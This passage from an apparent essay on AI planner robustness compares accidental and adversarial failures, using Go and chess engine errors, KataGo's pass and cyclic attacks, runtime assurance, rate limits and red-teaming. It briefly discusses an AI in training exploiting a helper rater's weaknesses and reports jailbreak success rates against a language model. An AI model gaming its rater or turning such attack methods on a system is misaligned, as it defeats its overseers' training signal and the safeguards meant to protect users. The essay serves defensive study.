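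Accidents outnumber successful attacks when qs is smaller than (1 − q)p, which in this example means fewer than about one attack a day. An attack can also cost more than an accident, because an attacker can wait for a moment when a mistake is expensive. If an accident costs $100 on average and an attack costs $10,000, one attack in a million tasks does as much damage as all the accidents.

Accidental failure is therefore the larger worry when few outsiders can influence the planner's inputs, or when they gain little by making it fail. This worry also grows when conditions change and the planner meets situations that were rare in training, because p then rises even without an attacker.

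An AI system in training can also act as the attacker. Developers sometimes train one AI system on the ratings of a second, helper system. The essay *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* argues that if the helper has exploitable weaknesses, the first system can get higher ratings by exploiting them than by doing the task. A commenter on the essay doubted that this is a serious problem and expected it mostly to make training somewhat less efficient. The Go attacks show that training against a frozen network can find its weaknesses when exploiting them is rewarded, but not how often this would happen if developers kept correcting the helper.

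### How often do strong programs err without an attacker?

In chess, researchers can measure accidental errors exactly in positions with up to seven pieces, because endgame tablebases store the result of perfect play for each position and the moves that achieve it. Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with the tablebases and counted a mistake whenever a move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

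With three pieces on the board, a strong Leela network without search made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions, and a search of 400 simulations removed them all. The table gives the results with four pieces, where each side has a king and one other piece.

| Other pieces | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
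| Queen and rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook and rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn and pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn and queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn and rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

The network alone erred in 0.23% of these positions, and the full program in 0.0035%, or about one in 29,000. The errors were spread very unevenly. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the network erred in 0.15% of the winning positions but 2% of the drawn ones, which make up only 3.4% of the total. An opponent who knew this would aim for the drawn positions.

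Harder endgames produce more errors. Sadmine and colleagues tested positions with up to five pieces, using a different version of Leela. Without search, it gave up the draw in 1.07% of drawn positions, compared with 1.67% for Stockfish. Some of Stockfish's errors would look strange to a human player. In 87% of the cases where it threw away a win with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, it was attacking that pawn, and people rarely miss the chance to capture an opponent's last pawn.

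For Go, Husna and Müller had KataGo play whole endgames against their exact solver, starting from positions that KataGo should win. With 500 visits, it won every game from an easier set of positions and 90.8% of games from a harder set. In the harder set, it had chosen a winning move in 98.3% of positions with only 100 visits. This difference is not surprising, because small error rates add up over a game. A player who is right 98.3% of the time makes six such decisions without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

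Judging programs only by their results against each other can hide such errors. Husna and Müller cite a study of Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Two top programs were thought to be almost perfect, but when researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

A tablebase is also a safeguard. A chess program that looks up its moves in one can't misplay a position the table covers, whatever its network computes. But tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, and a chess game starts with 32, so the program has to reach the endgame without this help.

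### What exact rules can do in Go

No table covers full-size Go, but ordinary code can enforce some rules exactly, as in Wang and colleagues' defence against the pass attack. After KataGo's search finishes, the code allows a pass only when KataGo has no legal move outside territory that is certain to remain its own. KataGo therefore has to capture the attacker's scattered stones, or make its territory certain in some other way, before it can end the game. The code also forbids KataGo to play inside that territory. Otherwise, unable to pass, KataGo might fill its own liberties until the opponent could capture its stones.

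To decide which territory is certain, KataGo uses an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976. For Black, it works like this:

1. List every black group and every region that black stones enclose. A region may contain both empty points and white stones.
2. Call a region vital to a group if all the region's empty points are liberties of that group. Remove every group that has fewer than two vital regions.
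3. Remove every region that has a stone from a removed group on its border.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

White can never capture the remaining groups, even if Black passes for the rest of the game. To capture one, White would have to fill both of its vital regions. But a white stone on the last empty point of the first region has no liberties, and it captures nothing because the black group still has a liberty in the second. The simplest case is a group with two eyes of one point each.

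The passing rule stopped the pass attack completely and weakened KataGo only slightly. The protected version won 45.6% of 1,000 games against the unprotected version when neither searched, and 46.1% when both used 2,048 visits.

However, the rule created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, neither player can safely move first. Wang and colleagues show a game in which Black has a seki in one corner and no useful moves elsewhere. The unprotected KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The protected version cannot pass, so it plays in the corner, loses its stones there and is beaten by 25.5 points. One attacker learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the protected KataGo but lost to the unprotected one.

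Benson's algorithm can't protect KataGo from the cyclic attack. The endangered ring usually lacks two vital regions, so the algorithm correctly fails to prove it safe. But it also fails to prove most midgame groups safe, because strong players leave a group unfinished as long as they can answer any threat to it. A program that strengthened every unproven group would waste moves throughout the game and lose to a good opponent.

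A useful rule for rings would have to separate the endangered ones from the safe ones. Code can count a ring's liberties exactly, but the count alone doesn't determine whether the ring survives. A ring with six liberties should beat an enemy group with three and lose to one with nine, if neither can escape or gain more liberties. The outcome may also depend on a ko or a possible connection to another group. Working this out means reading ahead through many lines of play, which KataGo's network and search already get wrong. Forbidding rings altogether would rule out many good moves, and it wouldn't cover rings with a stone missing, which KataGo also misjudges.

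### Checks and backups for agents

For software agents, a close equivalent of the passing rule is code that checks each proposed action before it happens. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients blocks every payment outside it, even if an attacker controls everything the planner reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the most robust defences for language-model agents in its tests restricted where each part of an action could come from, instead of trying to detect malicious text.

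Such a check needs a rule that code can apply without judging the planner's intentions. The check fails when harm depends on meaning. For example, an email to an approved recipient can still contain bad advice, and an agent that pays invoices has to accept some account numbers from outsiders. The rule can also block the right action, as in a seki.

A second network is a weaker kind of check, because its success rate is also an average. If it catches 99% of the blunders in the earlier example, accidents fall from one a day to one every hundred days. But an attacker who can test blunders against both networks will choose one of the 1% that the second network misses, and may succeed as often as before.

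Control engineers use a method called runtime assurance, which pairs a complex planner with a simple backup controller. Let B be the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. Before each action, a monitor checks whether every state that could follow lies in B. If so, the planner may act; otherwise, the backup takes over. A machine that starts in B therefore never leaves it, however badly the planner performs.

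For a self-driving car, the backup might brake. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. A half-second delay adds 10 metres. The monitor must therefore start braking before the car comes within 50 metres of a stationary obstacle, even if the planner expects to steer around it. The guarantee depends on the sensors detecting the obstacle and on these numbers being right. On an icy road that halves the braking force, the car needs 90 metres.

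Software agents often lack a safe equivalent of braking. Stopping to ask a person works before the agent makes a purchase, but it can't recall a sent message and may leave a transfer half finished. An attacker could also trigger this backup repeatedly to put the agent out of service. In Go, a backup would probably be easier to find than a monitor. Amateurs beat the cyclic attacker, so a much weaker program might do as the backup, but the monitor would have to recognize that a ring is in danger.

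### Slowing an attacker down

Limiting repeated use can delay an attacker who has no copy of the planner. At a limit of 1,000 games a day per account, one account would need about three months to play as many games as the pass attacker played in training, and nearly three years to play as many as the cyclic attacker did. A thousand accounts together would need about a day to play that many.

The limits therefore guarantee little unless the operator can tell who controls each account. They also do nothing against an attack developed on a similar open system. Outside games, an attacker may need far fewer attempts, and a strict limit would inconvenience ordinary customers who use an agent heavily.

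Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that remember earlier attempts or keep updating the victim while an attacker learns. Memory could help flag a long series of nearly identical inputs, and updates could change the planner before the attacker perfects a method. Neither defence is guaranteed to work, and no published study appears to have tested either in Go.

Defending a planner by updating it after failures requires detecting those failures promptly and reliably. A loss at Go is known as soon as the game ends, but a company may not discover for months that its agent leaked a file. If the planner learns from everything it encounters, an attacker can also feed it misleading examples. And an attacker who prepares on a private copy may need only one attempt on the real system, which leaves no earlier failure to learn from.

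### Training an attacker before release

Before releasing a planner, developers can also train an attacker to look for its weaknesses. Ordinary use is a poor substitute, since years of it did not expose KataGo's weaknesses.

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't find a weakness within its budget, so testers need to try more than one method. For example, one attacker used rings of stones against KataGo's December 2023 network, and another found the unrelated gift attack.

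Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, but other ways of searching for weaknesses take less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't train an opponent. It finds situations where a system performs badly through quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of situations, alters them and retains the most damaging of each kind. Testers still have to check whether a real opponent could bring those situations about.

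Developers can use attacks to train a stronger defence, and should then test it with attackers not used in training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports such a test on a language model that had trained against an attacking model. For two established methods that write readable jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. For a third method, GCG, it fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defence mainly targeted readable prompts, so testing with those alone would have made it look stronger than it was.

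For others to use the results, developers need to report how hard they tried to find successful attacks. They should include the computation used (counting what went into any earlier attacker they started from), the attacker's access to the planner, the planner's search or thinking time, and any failed training runs. Finding no successful attacks after one GPU-day is much weaker evidence of robustness than finding none after a thousand.

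Outside games, the hardest part of testing against attacks is building an environment that resembles real use. An attacker may need a million attempts, so a program has to run them and judge each result. In Go, a program can do this perfectly by applying the rules, but a simulated road or office omits details that a real attacker can exploit.
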